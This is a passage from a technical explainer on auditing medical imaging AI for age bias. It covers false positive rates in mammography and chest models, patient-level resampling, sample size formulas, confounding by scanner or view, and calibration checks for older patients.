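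Even with an association this strong, most high scores do not correspond to a cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that 38% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, followed an exam with an AI score in the top 10%. Norway has about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 exams, so roughly 7 of every 1,000 women in that top 10% would have one.

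The cancer is not always visible on the earlier image, even in hindsight. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms taken before 119 interval cancers in Switzerland, and the radiologists found visible signs in 31%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a similar review of 46 interval cancers, in which radiologists judged that 17% were clear misses, 41% had left no sign, and the rest had shown faint signs. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* notes that the area an AI marks need not be where the cancer later appears. Some early flags may therefore reflect a generally higher risk rather than a tumour the AI has spotted.

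MRI can check more directly whether flagged women are healthy. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, offered an MRI scan to Swedish women who had a negative mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%. Of the 559 women scanned, 36 had cancer, or 64 per 1,000. In an earlier Dutch trial that chose women by breast density, MRI found cancer in 16.5 per 1,000. More than nine in ten of the Swedish women scanned had no cancer that MRI could find, although 24 with suspicious findings had not finished their follow-up. The AI tool also scored underlying risk and how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, so the results might differ for a tool that only scores signs of cancer. Only about a third of the invited women took part.

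Some high scores are false alarms. In the high-scoring but cancer-free exams that Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the calcium deposits that the AI marked were scattered throughout the breast, a pattern that none of the 120 cancers in a comparison group showed. None of the false alarms was a spiculated mass (a lump with spiky edges), the most common finding among the cancers. However, the team picked only exams that both radiologists originally rated normal, so the sample leaves out the women whose images looked most worrying.

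Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence on age, although the false positives they studied came from radiologists, not AI. Over 20 years, 11.3% of women with a false positive developed breast cancer, compared with 7.3% of the comparison group. Women aged 60 to 75 with a false positive had about twice the rate of breast cancer of women the same age without one (hazard ratio 2.02), while for women in their 40s the ratio was 1.38. An older woman's false positive may therefore be a more meaningful warning than a younger woman's. Mao's team suggest that radiologists recall women with dense breasts partly because the tissue is hard to read, whereas a recall in a less dense breast more often follows a suspicious finding.

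The timing suggests two causes. In the breast that prompted the recall, the cancer rate was 2.57 times as high as in women without a false positive during the first two years, and 1.51 times as high after ten years. Missed tumours and benign growths that can precede cancer would produce this pattern. In the other breast, the rate showed no clear increase at first but later settled at about 1.4 times as high, which would fit a general susceptibility to cancer.

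### Telling a justified excess from an unjustified one

Pfohl and colleagues suggest asking how the data came to differ between groups. Applied to age, their framework separates three situations that can all produce the same gap in FPR:

- The disease is more common in older patients but looks the same at every age, as in this section's example. A model that estimates risk correctly will then flag more healthy older people, and the excess is justified.
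- The disease is equally common at every age but the image changes, as when a healthy old brain resembles a diseased one. An age correction can then remove much of the excess without making the risks less accurate.
- Researchers chose patients and controls in a way that depended on both disease and age, as with the ECG controls who were 13 years too young. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on such a collection can give wrong risks in a clinic.

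Real datasets usually mix all three, so researchers need to know the prevalence at each age in the clinic where they will use the model. The earlier shortcut example used the same arithmetic, but its starting odds came from how the researchers had assembled the collection.

Calibration is necessary to justify an excess, but it isn't enough. A model that gave every 80-year-old in the example a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, and at a threshold of 10% it would flag every healthy one. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. If the disease added only 1.5 to *x* at age 80, a calibrated model would have an FPR of 23% at that age instead of 16%. A sharper scan or a better model might remove that increase, so an excess is fully justified only if it remains when the model makes the best possible use of the image.

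Whether the excess is justified also depends on the decision that follows. Of the flagged Norwegian women, 8% had cancer four to six years later. That is a good reason to follow women with high scores more closely, but a much weaker reason to do a biopsy on the day of the scan, when many of those cancers may not have existed.

Later diagnoses can support an excess of flags among older patients only if researchers compare the flagged patients with unflagged patients of the same age. Otherwise the comparison may mostly measure age, as it did with the mismatched ECG controls. Mao's matched controls and Gjesvik's comparison of a woman's two breasts avoid this problem.

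## How do you audit error rates across age?

To audit a model for age bias, a hospital runs it on images of its own past patients, finds out which of them had the disease, and compares the model's error rates at different ages. The hospital needs the model's scores but not its code or training data. The harder parts are finding enough older patients who are known to be healthy, and telling whether a gap between age groups comes from ageing, chance, or some other difference between old and young patients, such as the scanner used.

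### A procedure for a hospital

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, describe a general way to check medical AI for errors. They think a hospital gets most of the benefit of full access to a model just by running new cases through it and recording the outputs. Adapted to age, an audit could go like this:

1. Write down what the clinic uses the model for, which diagnosis counts as the disease, and the decision threshold. In the earlier glaucoma example, the model decides who goes to hospital for tests, the outcome could be a specialist's diagnosis within a year, and the threshold is 0.5.
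2. Choose the age bands before looking at any results. Someone who picks them afterwards can place them where the gap happens to look largest.
3. Take every patient who had the scan in a set period, including those the model would clear, and establish who had the disease from a reference test or from follow-up.
4. Run the version of the model that the clinic uses, and record each score along with the patient's age, sex, scanner, earlier surgery and other illnesses.
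5. Plot the scores of the disease-free patients against age, and draw the threshold as a horizontal line.
6. Compute FPR, sensitivity and AUROC in each age band, with confidence intervals, and fit a smooth curve of FPR against age in years.
7. Look through the images of the falsely flagged older patients for features they share.

An audit can most easily go wrong at step 3. Suppose a clinic sees 100 healthy 80-year-olds and the model flags 20 of them. Those 20 have hospital tests, and so do 10 of the other 80, for unrelated reasons. If the auditor counts only patients with a test result, the FPR appears to be 20 out of 30, or 67%, when it is really 20%. The auditor therefore has to include the patients the model cleared, using follow-up for those who weren't tested. But at older ages, more patients die or move into care before follow-up ends, and dropping them leaves a healthier group than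 the clinic sees.

In the plot from step 5, the FPR at a given age is the share of dots above the line, so it depends more on the highest scores than on the typical one. If the upper edge of the cloud rises with age but the middle stays level, a minority of older patients probably have some feature that the model mistakes for disease, such as calcium or a surgical scar. If the whole cloud rises, the cause is more likely to be normal ageing or a link with age that the model learned.

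The curve in step 6 is useful because an "80 or over" band groups people aged 80 with people aged 95. The logistic curves behind the separation coefficient can only rise or only fall with age, so a curve that can change direction is safer.

### Is the problem the ranking or the threshold?

If the scores of all 80-year-olds are higher, a hospital can remove the gap in false positive rate by using a higher threshold at that age. If the model is worse at telling sick 80-year-olds from healthy ones, no threshold will make it perform as well as it does at 60. Improving its performance at 80 would take a better model or more information about the patient.

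In the earlier worked example, ageing added 0.5 per decade to a measurement *x*, the disease added 2, and the clinic flagged everyone with an *x* of 1 or more. Suppose instead that the disease adds only 1.5 at age 80.

| | Age 60 | Age 80, scores shifted | Age 80, disease also harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR at the shared threshold | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 84% | 98% | 93% |
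| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity if the threshold moves to give an FPR of 16% | 84% | 84% | 69% |

The two versions have the same FPR at age 80, so an auditor can't tell them apart by FPR alone but can by the last row. The auditor sets a separate threshold for each age band so that all bands have the same FPR, then compares their sensitivities. Repeating this at every FPR gives each band's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the curves coincide but the shared threshold falls at different points on them, the gap in error rates comes from the threshold.

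Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found that pattern between white and Black patients, using a model that labels chest radiographs as having no finding. The AUROCs did not differ significantly, but specificity did. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found the other pattern between age groups. Their model for enlarged hearts had an FPR of 8% in patients over 60 and 5% in younger ones. Sensitivity was lower in the older group, at 45% against 51%, whereas a simple upward shift in scores would have raised it. The AUROC was also lower, at 0.83 against 0.88. A different threshold for the older patients could improve one of the two error rates only by worsening the other.

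Comparing Youden's J (sensitivity minus FPR) between groups, a common shortcut, can mislead. In the table, J is 68 points at age 60 and 48 points at age 80 with shifted scores, although the model ranks patients equally well at both ages.

An audit can also easily miss a ranking problem in a small group. To test this, Lotfinia and colleagues added random noise to the scores of the smallest group in their chest data. Their test detected the resulting AUROC gap only 25% of the time when it was about 0.04, and 64% of the time when it was about 0.08. A hospital should therefore be slow to conclude that the threshold is the only problem. In the team's own chest classifiers, many age gaps were in ranking as well as in FPR.

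### Resampling patients, not images

To find out whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would produce, Lotfinia and colleagues draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original patients. Some patients appear twice and others not at all, and each patient comes with all of their images. For each draw, they record how far every group's FPR has moved from its value in the full data. The highest of these movements minus the lowest is a gap due to chance alone. After 1,000 draws,

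*p* = (1 + number of draws with a chance gap at least as large as the real gap) ÷ (1 + number of draws)

Drawing patients rather than images matters because hospital patients often have several radiographs. One of the team's test sets has 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, or about four each. If a model wrongly flags a healthy woman with a wide heart, it will probably flag her other three radiographs too. A test that counts images treats these as four independent errors and underestimates how much the FPR can vary by chance.

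To measure the effect, the team shuffled the recorded race among patients 100 times, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. They ran tests for 13 findings with two image models. On the shuffled data, a sound test should give a *p* below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

| Measure | Share of tests with *p* below 0.05, counting images | Share of tests with *p* below 0.05, resampling patients |
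|---|---|---|
| FPR | 52% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 6.5% |
| AUROC | 13% | 6% |

When the tests counted images rather than patients, half of the FPR tests found a gap where none existed. The experiment used race, but the same would happen with age bands, because the error depends only on patients having more than one image. A hospital without resampling software can keep one image per patient, as Sutariya and Petersen did for chest radiographs. They kept the image with the most disease labels, but a random choice is better for an age audit because their method favours images taken when patients were sickest.

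The draws also show how large a gap has to be before the test can detect it. Lotfinia and colleagues report a critical value for each test:

*d* = average chance gap + 1.645 × standard deviation of the chance gaps

An observed gap smaller than *d* will not be statistically significant. An audit will miss a true gap of exactly *d* about half the time, so it can reliably detect only larger gaps. For race gaps in AUROC at one hospital, the typical *d* was 0.082, so the team could not rule out moderate differences in ranking performance.

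An audit of 13 findings on three measures involves 39 tests, and about two of them would have a *p* below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real differences. Two common corrections are the Holm–Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of even one false positive, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Lotfinia and colleagues use Benjamini–Hochberg. If five tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.035 and 0.30, Holm–Bonferroni compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure, and counts two as significant. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and counts four. A hospital looking for possible harm may prefer the more lenient method, provided it then checks the results on new patients. Liu and colleagues say that subgroup tests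 can only point to possible problems, which need confirming in a large enough sample.

### How many patients over 80 are enough?

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the number of patients an audit needs. For two groups of equal size, with rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the number needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × (*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)) ÷ (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

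The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at a significance level of 0.05. For FPR, *n* includes only patients without the disease, and for sensitivity it includes only patients with it.

Suppose a glaucoma clinic wants to compare patients over 80 with younger ones, and 10% of its patients over 80 have glaucoma.

| Gap to detect | Needed over 80 | Total patients over 80 |
|---|---|---|
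| FPR of 20%, against 10% in younger patients | 197 healthy | 219 |
| FPR of 15%, against 10% | 683 healthy | 759 |
| Sensitivity of 75%, against 85% | 248 with glaucoma | 2,480 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes more than three times as many patients. Sensitivity is much harder to audit than the false positive rate, because most patients don't have the disease. In Bahl's breast screening study, radiologists found about 11 cancers per 1,000 exams in women aged 80 and over. At that rate, it would take more than 22,000 exams to find 248 cancers.

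Younger patients are usually easier to find, and including more of them slightly reduces the number of older patients needed. With 2,000 healthy younger patients, the clinic needs 131 healthy patients over 80 in the first row instead of 197. If it has only 60 healthy patients over 80, the smallest rise it can reliably detect is from 10% to about 26%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that for the very smallest groups, the evidence can stay inconclusive however large the disparity looks.

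A hospital may want to know the false positive rate (FPR) for patients over 80 without comparing it with another rate. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out Buderer's formula for the number of patients needed. To measure an FPR of about 20% to within 5 points either way, the hospital needs 246 patients over 80 who don't have the disease.

All these numbers assume one image per patient. In the chest data of Lotfinia and colleagues, the gaps in FPR that arose by chance were about twice as large as the number of images would predict. With gaps that large, an audit that uses every radiograph from each patient would need about four times as many images as the formula gives.

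Singh and colleagues also let the auditor set a tolerance and test whether the gap exceeds it. This suits age, since a calibrated model will flag more healthy people in a group with more disease. They suggest basing the tolerance on care before the model was introduced, which here could mean the radiologists' own FPR at each age. Using a tolerance requires a larger sample. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the audit in the first row of the table would need 401 healthy patients over 80.

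An audit that finds no significant gap is hard to interpret. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three possible explanations: there is no gap, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore recommends reporting an audit's statistical power, correction for multiple tests and assumptions alongside the estimates. A hospital that wants to show that its model works equally well at all ages has to show instead that the gap is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

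### Scanners, views and other illnesses

Older patients often have their images taken differently. Radiographers usually X-ray patients who are too ill to stand from front to back (AP), which makes the heart look larger than the standard back-to-front view (PA) does. Bissoto and colleagues' model detected 59% of enlarged hearts on PA images and 46% on AP images. If a hospital takes more AP images of its oldest patients, some of the age gap comes from the difference in views. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter narrowed a race gap in missed disease just by setting a separate threshold for each view.

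Pooling data from several hospitals can produce an age gap in error rates even when no single hospital has one. For example, a model might have an FPR of 10% at hospital A and 30% at hospital B, regardless of the patient's age, because the scanners differ. If A contributes 800 healthy patients under 70 and 200 over, while B contributes 200 under and 800 over, the pooled FPR is 14% under 70 and 26% over 70. This is a good reason to test each hospital separately, and each scanner within a hospital. Liu and colleagues show brain MRI data in which, before any correction, scans differed most by hospital. They warn that a disease classifier could learn to recognise the hospital if one site contributed more patients than healthy controls.

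*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for finding bias in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how strongly it is linked to the diagnosis, and detectability, which is how easily a network can read it from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. In 25,331 skin images, the year of the picture scored 0.052 for utility and 0.862 for detectability, and the image's height and width scored similarly. Age scored 0.035 and 0.112. The picture's size and year probably reveal the camera or the clinic. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes how such a shortcut can arise when one clinic specialises in cancer and has its own cameras, with rulers often in the frame. If that clinic's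 patients were also older, an audit by age alone would make a camera effect look like an age effect.

Illnesses and implants that become more common with age cause similar confusion. In the breast studies described earlier, scars and biopsy clips roughly doubled the FPR. Bissoto and colleagues had a program sort chest radiographs into 15 groups by the model's scores and by features from a general-purpose image model, without using patient records. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups. Pacemakers were unusually common in one of the least accurate groups, which had an FPR of 24%. In the worst group, the model flagged nearly every healthy patient, which is partly expected because the program had used the model's own high scores to form the group. None of the recorded details could explain why some groups differed.

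An auditor can separate these effects by comparing patients of different ages within the same hospital, view and illness. When there are too few patients for that, a regression can estimate the effect of age while holding the other factors constant. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026), in *Fairboard*, did this for 18 models that outline brain tumours on MRI. Tumour type, tumour grade and the extent of surgery had large effects on accuracy, while age had small and inconsistent ones. Outlining a tumour is a different task from scoring risk, so these findings may not apply to risk scores.

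The unadjusted gap in false positive rates is still worth reporting. If older patients get more false alarms because more of them have pacemakers, they have unnecessary tests all the same. Adjustment helps find the cause of the gap, while the unadjusted rates show how many people are affected.

Age can also explain other gaps. Most of the insurance gaps described earlier were no longer significant within age bands, so Lotfinia and colleagues recommend using age bands to check any attribute that correlates with age.

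### Rebalancing the test set

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, handle several such factors at once by resampling the test set. The final version appeared in 2023 as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The team drew images at random, with repeats, until the race groups had similar ages and disease rates. They set the threshold to give an overall FPR of 20% and compared the groups before and after, on two chest collections. (A false positive for "no finding" is a missed disease.)

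| Output and collection | FPR in white patients, before → after | FPR in Black patients, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 25% → 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs, CheXpert | 21% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| Fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR | 22% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

The race gap for "no finding" mostly disappeared, so it came largely from differences in age and disease between the groups. In CheXpert, the Black patients were on average seven years younger than the white patients. The model tended to place younger patients near "no finding", so age may explain part of the apparent race gap. Most of the gap for fluid around the lungs remained.

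To use the method for an age audit, a hospital would select patients so that every age band had the same mix of sex, imaging view, scanner and other illnesses. Matching only disease prevalence across bands would not change a band's false positive rate or sensitivity at a fixed threshold, because the false positive rate is calculated only from patients without the disease, and sensitivity only from patients with it.

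Glocker and colleagues note that resampling can't correct wrong labels. It also adds no new patients, yet their confidence intervals narrowed after resampling. For the sensitivity of "no finding" in Black CheXpert patients, the interval went from 80% to 88% before resampling to 80% to 82% after it. Repeated copies of the same images make a result look more certain than it is, so an auditor should estimate uncertainty from the original patients.

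### Audit tools from 2025 and 2026

Several free tools do parts of this work.

| Tool | What the hospital supplies | What it produces | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| meval (2025) | Scores, diagnoses and patient details | Error rates by group, with confidence intervals and corrected *p*-values | Skin images and chest radiographs |
| G-AUDIT (2025) | A labelled dataset, no model | A ranking of likely shortcuts | Skin images, medical notes, intensive care records |
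| Fairboard (2026) | Accuracy figures for each patient, with or without tumour outlines | Regressions of accuracy on age and other factors, without any programming | Brain tumour MRI |
| KAISEN (2026) | Risk scores, diagnoses and patient groups | Gaps in error rates, a check for causes, and monitoring over time | Simulated patients |

For a hospital that has bought a finished model, the tool that comes closest to the procedure above is meval. It leaves out groups below a minimum size and can group patients by combinations of attributes, such as age and sex. The chest analysis in the meval paper included only one radiograph per patient, and a hospital using the tool should do the same.

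The KAISEN software's check for causes was right in all 144 simulated cases when Roy and colleagues gave it the right features to examine. With the wrong features, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and gave no warning. They also found that an alarm level tuned on one simulated group of patients did not work reliably on others. A hospital that monitors its model over time should therefore expect to reset the alarm for its own patients.

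### What each result suggests

A hospital's options after an audit depend on who controls the model. According to Liu and colleagues, developers can retrain the model or change its threshold, while users can have people check its output more closely, limit its use or withdraw it.

| Pattern in the audit | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| FPR and sensitivity both rise with age, and the ROC curves match | Scores rise with age, because of normal ageing, a shortcut or a real difference in risk | Check whether predicted risks match observed disease at each age before changing the threshold |
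| FPR and sensitivity both fall with age, and the ROC curves match | Scores fall with age, so the model misses more disease in older patients | Make the same check, and review missed cases in older patients first |
| FPR rises with age, and the ROC curve is worse in older patients | The disease is harder to see at older ages, or the training data had too few older patients | Ask the developer for a better model, and have a person check older patients' flags |
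| The gap disappears within each hospital, scanner or view | Differences in how the images were made | Standardise the images, or set thresholds by scanner or view |
| Only the highest scores rise with age | A feature that some older patients have, such as calcium, scars or a pacemaker | Review the false positives, and send patients with that feature to a human reader |
| Many falsely flagged older patients later develop the disease | Undiagnosed disease, or a correct forecast of future risk | Follow patients for longer, and compare them with unflagged patients of the same age |
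| No significant gap, but the smallest detectable gap is large | Too few older patients to tell | Collect more patients, or combine the results of separate tests at several hospitals |

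## How do you check whether predicted risks hold for older patients?

An auditor can check a model's predicted risks for older patients by adding them up and comparing the total with the number of those patients who turned out to have the disease. Older patients need a separate check because errors in opposite directions at different ages can cancel out in a total for all ages. Recent evaluations of mammography risk models often compare how well a model ranks women by risk within different age groups, but seldom show whether the predicted risks are accurate for each group.

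### Right in total, wrong at every age

Suppose a model gives 3,000 younger patients a 2% risk and 1,000 older patients a 12% risk, with these invented outcomes.

| | Patients | Predicted risk | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 120 | 4% |
| Older | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 60 | 6% |
| All | 4,000 | 4.5% on average | 180 | 180 | 4.5% |

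The predicted and actual totals match exactly, but the model predicts double the real risk for older patients and half the real risk for younger patients. A clinic with a decision threshold of 10% would flag every older patient, because the model predicts a 12% risk for them when their real risk is 6%.

A plot of observed against predicted risk can expose an error related to age when younger and older patients have different predicted risks, but it can miss one when their predicted risks are the same. Suppose 500 younger and 500 older patients all get a predicted risk of 10%, and 80 of the younger and 20 of the older have the disease. That makes 100 cases in 1,000 patients, exactly as predicted, but the real risks are 16% for the younger patients and 4% for the older ones. Auditors therefore have to separate patients by age before comparing predictions with outcomes.

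### Four measures of calibration

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), which is the number of patients with the disease divided by the sum of their predicted risks. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk. In the table, the ratio is 120 ÷ 60 = 2 for the younger patients, 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5 for the older ones and 1 for everyone together. Some studies invert the ratio. *Models for predicting risk of endometrial cancer*, for example, lists expected-to-observed ratios, so a value of 0.55 there means that a model predicted too little disease.

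To get an approximate 95% confidence interval, the auditor multiplies and divides the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √((1 − observed risk) ÷ observed cases))

For the older patients, this gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.64, so chance can't explain the gap. With about 100 observed cases, the interval extends roughly 20% either side of the ratio. If 2% of patients in an age band develop the disease, the auditor needs about 5,000 patients in that band to observe 100 cases.

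The other measures use log odds, ln(risk ÷ (1 − risk)). The calibration intercept, *a*, shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. The auditor fits this equation to the patients in one age band:

log odds of disease = *a* + log odds of the predicted risk

The ideal value of *a* is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. The older patients' observed odds are 60/940, or 0.064, and their predicted odds are 12/88, or 0.136, so *a* is ln(0.064 ÷ 0.136) = −0.76. For the younger patients *a* is 0.71, and for everyone together it is 0.

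The calibration slope, *b*, shows whether the predictions are too spread out:

log odds of disease = *a* + *b* × log odds of the predicted risk

The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, relative to the average. The slope for all 4,000 patients in the table is 0.22, which shows an error that the overall ratio and intercept do not. You can calculate the slope within an age band only if its patients have a range of predicted risks, as they do with real models.

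A slope below 1 in older patients can mean that the disease is harder to see at that age. In the earlier worked examples, the disease raised a measurement *x* by 2, except in one variation where it raised *x* by only 1.5 at age 80. A model that used 2 for every age would have a slope of 0.75 in those 80-year-olds. If 10% of them had the disease, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to a real risk of 81%, and a predicted risk of 2% to a real risk of 4%.

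A calibration curve shows the same comparison at every level of risk. The auditor sorts the patients in an age band by predicted risk, divides them into ten equal groups and plots each group's observed risk against its average predicted risk. For points on the diagonal, the two risks match. When there are few older patients, three or four groups give more reliable estimates than ten.

For future risk, the auditor also has to account for patients who leave before follow-up ends. *Breast cancer risk prediction with a modified BOADICEA model in Danish women* uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each woman only while she is under observation. The choice of method matters most in old age, because more patients die of other causes first. Suppose 80-year-old women would have a 3% chance of a breast cancer diagnosis within five years if nobody died of other causes, but 20% of them do die of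 other causes in that time. Doctors would then diagnose cancer in only about 2.7% of them. If a model correctly predicts the 3% risk, a simple count gives an O/E of 0.9, which looks like overestimation. Kaplan–Meier avoids this mismatch because it also estimates the risk without other deaths. But the 3% still overstates how many of these women will be diagnosed in that period.

### Using age in years

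Age bands hide differences within them, so an auditor can also treat age as a continuous variable:

log odds of disease = log odds of the predicted risk + *f*(age)

Here *f* is a smooth curve that the auditor fits to the data. It works like a calibration intercept for each year of age, so a well-calibrated model has an *f* of about 0 at every age. If everyone in the first table were either 50 or 70, *f* would be 0.71 at 50 and −0.76 at 70, and the ratio of actual to predicted odds of disease would roughly halve with each decade of age.

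A model can have an *f* of 0 at some age and still have the wrong slope there. To check for this, the auditor multiplies the log odds of the predicted risk by a second smooth curve, *g*(age), which should stay close to 1. Estimating both curves takes many more patients than estimating *f* alone, especially at the oldest ages.

### Why some summary errors mislead in small groups

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a popular one-number summary of calibration. The auditor groups patients by predicted risk, measures the gap between predicted and observed risk in each group, and averages the sizes of the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Because this average ignores whether each gap is positive or negative, chance gaps don't cancel out. The ECE therefore tends to be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, and larger in smaller samples.

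Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a risk of about 10%, and the auditor calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) by dividing patients into ten equal groups. With 10,000 younger patients, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.8 percentage points. With 100 patients over 80, it produces about 7 points. The model would look nine times worse in the older patients, although every risk was correct. It is fairer to compare each age group's ECE with the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have on the same patients, which the auditor can estimate by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the predicted risks. Even then, the ECE doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk.

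The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), depends heavily on prevalence. Lower scores are better, but a model that correctly gave every 60-year-old a 2% risk and every 80-year-old a 10% risk would score 0.02 at 60 and 0.09 at 80. The score also changes little when a small risk is wrong by a large proportion. The younger patients in the first table have a Brier score of 0.0388, and predicting half their actual risk accounts for only 0.0004 of it.

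### Data with equal numbers of cases and controls

Most diseases are uncommon, so researchers often build collections with equal numbers of diseased patients (cases) and healthy ones (controls). A network trained on such a collection learns a starting risk of 50%, so its predicted risks will be far too high in a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease. This error doesn't change how the network ranks patients, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

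The correction replaces the collection's starting odds with the clinic's:

corrected odds = model's odds × (clinic's prevalence odds ÷ collection's prevalence odds)

The prevalence odds are the number of diseased patients divided by the number of healthy ones. They are 1 in a balanced collection and 1/49 at a prevalence of 2%. A predicted risk of 90% in the balanced collection is odds of 9. At a prevalence of 2%, those odds become 9/49, which is a risk of 16%.

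Disease prevalence usually rises with age, so predicted risks have to be corrected for prevalence separately at each age. For example, a model trained on data with 50% prevalence might give a 60-year-old and an 80-year-old the same 90% risk. If 2% of the clinic's 60-year-olds and 10% of its 80-year-olds have the disease, the corrected risks are 16% and 50%. Using the average prevalence of 6% would give both patients 36%, which is too high for the 60-year-old and too low for the 80-year-old.

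Those figures assume that the cases and controls had the same mix of ages. If they did not, the odds of disease in the collection also vary with age. In the earlier shortcut example, the collection was balanced overall, but the odds of disease were 4 to 1 among 70-year-olds and 1 to 4 among 50-year-olds. Suppose a clinic has a prevalence of 5% at both ages and a scan gives no evidence either way, so the real risk is 5% for either patient. The model scores the 70-year-old at 80% and the 50-year-old at 20%. Correcting both scores with the collection's overall odds of 1 to 1 gives 17% and 1.3%. Correcting each score with the odds for that patient's age gives 5% for both.

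The correction works only if the cases and controls in the collection resemble the diseased and healthy patients at the clinic. It would fail if, for example, researchers had chosen only severe cases or unusually healthy controls.

Case-control test data cause the same problem. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* therefore treats its calibration results as comparisons between models, not as a test of whether predicted risks are accurate in the population. An auditor who knows the clinic's prevalence can correct for this by weighting the test data. At a prevalence of 2%, each control in a balanced test set counts 49 times as much as each case. The auditor calculates the weight separately for each age band.

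### Searching combined groups without a list

Checking calibration by age alone can miss errors in smaller groups. If a model overestimates risk in older women and underestimates it in older men, it may look well calibrated for older patients overall. Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about accuracy in *Representational ethical model calibration*. They describe a model that is more accurate for young women than for men of any age, but less accurate for elderly women, so comparing men with women shows no difference.

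An auditor can't list every combination of characteristics in advance. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, avoided the need for a list by using a test that Feng and colleagues published in 2023. They applied it to the winning entry in a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on magnified skin images. The test for overestimated risk works like this:

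1. Train eight small models on some of the patients to predict each patient's real risk from age, sex, the site of the lesion, the hospital, the competition model's score and features from inside that model.
2. In the remaining patients, use each small model to pick out those whose scores are probably too high.
3. Add up the actual gaps between score and outcome in the chosen patients, giving more weight to those with larger expected gaps.
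4. Take the largest of the eight totals and compare it with totals simulated for a perfectly calibrated model.
5. Shuffle one characteristic at a time among the patients. The more the total falls, the more that characteristic matters.

The test for underestimated risk is the same, except that it picks out patients whose scores are probably too low.

Dominique and colleagues ran both tests on 10,982 images from the competition, 2.4% of which showed melanoma, and on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, 16% of which did. They found significant miscalibration with both tests on both sets of images. On the competition images, the total was 127 for overestimation and 8 for underestimation. On the New York images, the totals were about equal, at 9.3 and 9.5. One likely reason for the difference is that the developers had added images from earlier competitions because they had too few melanomas,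 which would raise the model's starting risk much as a balanced collection does.

Age was the most important characteristic in all four tests, apart from the model's own score. The AUROC did not reflect this on the competition images, where it was 0.942 in patients under 50 and 0.951 in those 50 or over.

The team also tested two of the many networks that make up the winning entry. Age was again an important factor in overestimated risk for the network that used only images. For the network that also used details such as the patient's age and sex, age was a main factor on the New York images but not on the competition images. Giving a network the patient's age may therefore help, but two networks are weak evidence.

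The test has a tolerance of zero in this study, so even tiny errors count if there are enough patients. The importance of age also doesn't show which patients get risks that are too high, or by how much. Error rates give some idea of this. At a threshold that caught about 95% of melanomas in the New York images, the model flagged 46% of harmless lesions in patients under 65 and 76% in those aged 65 or over. Melanoma was about twice as common in the older group's images, so even a calibrated model would have flagged a larger share of their harmless lesions. An O/E ratio for each group would show how much of the gap is due to overestimated risk.

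### Mammography risk models

Calibration matters particularly for models that predict five-year breast cancer risk, because doctors use the percentage itself. Healthcare in Europe (2026) reports that US guidelines now recommend that women aged 35 or over with an AI-based five-year risk above 1.7% consider an MRI scan as well as a yearly mammogram. If a model predicted twice the true risk for older women, an older woman with a true risk of 0.9% would exceed that threshold.

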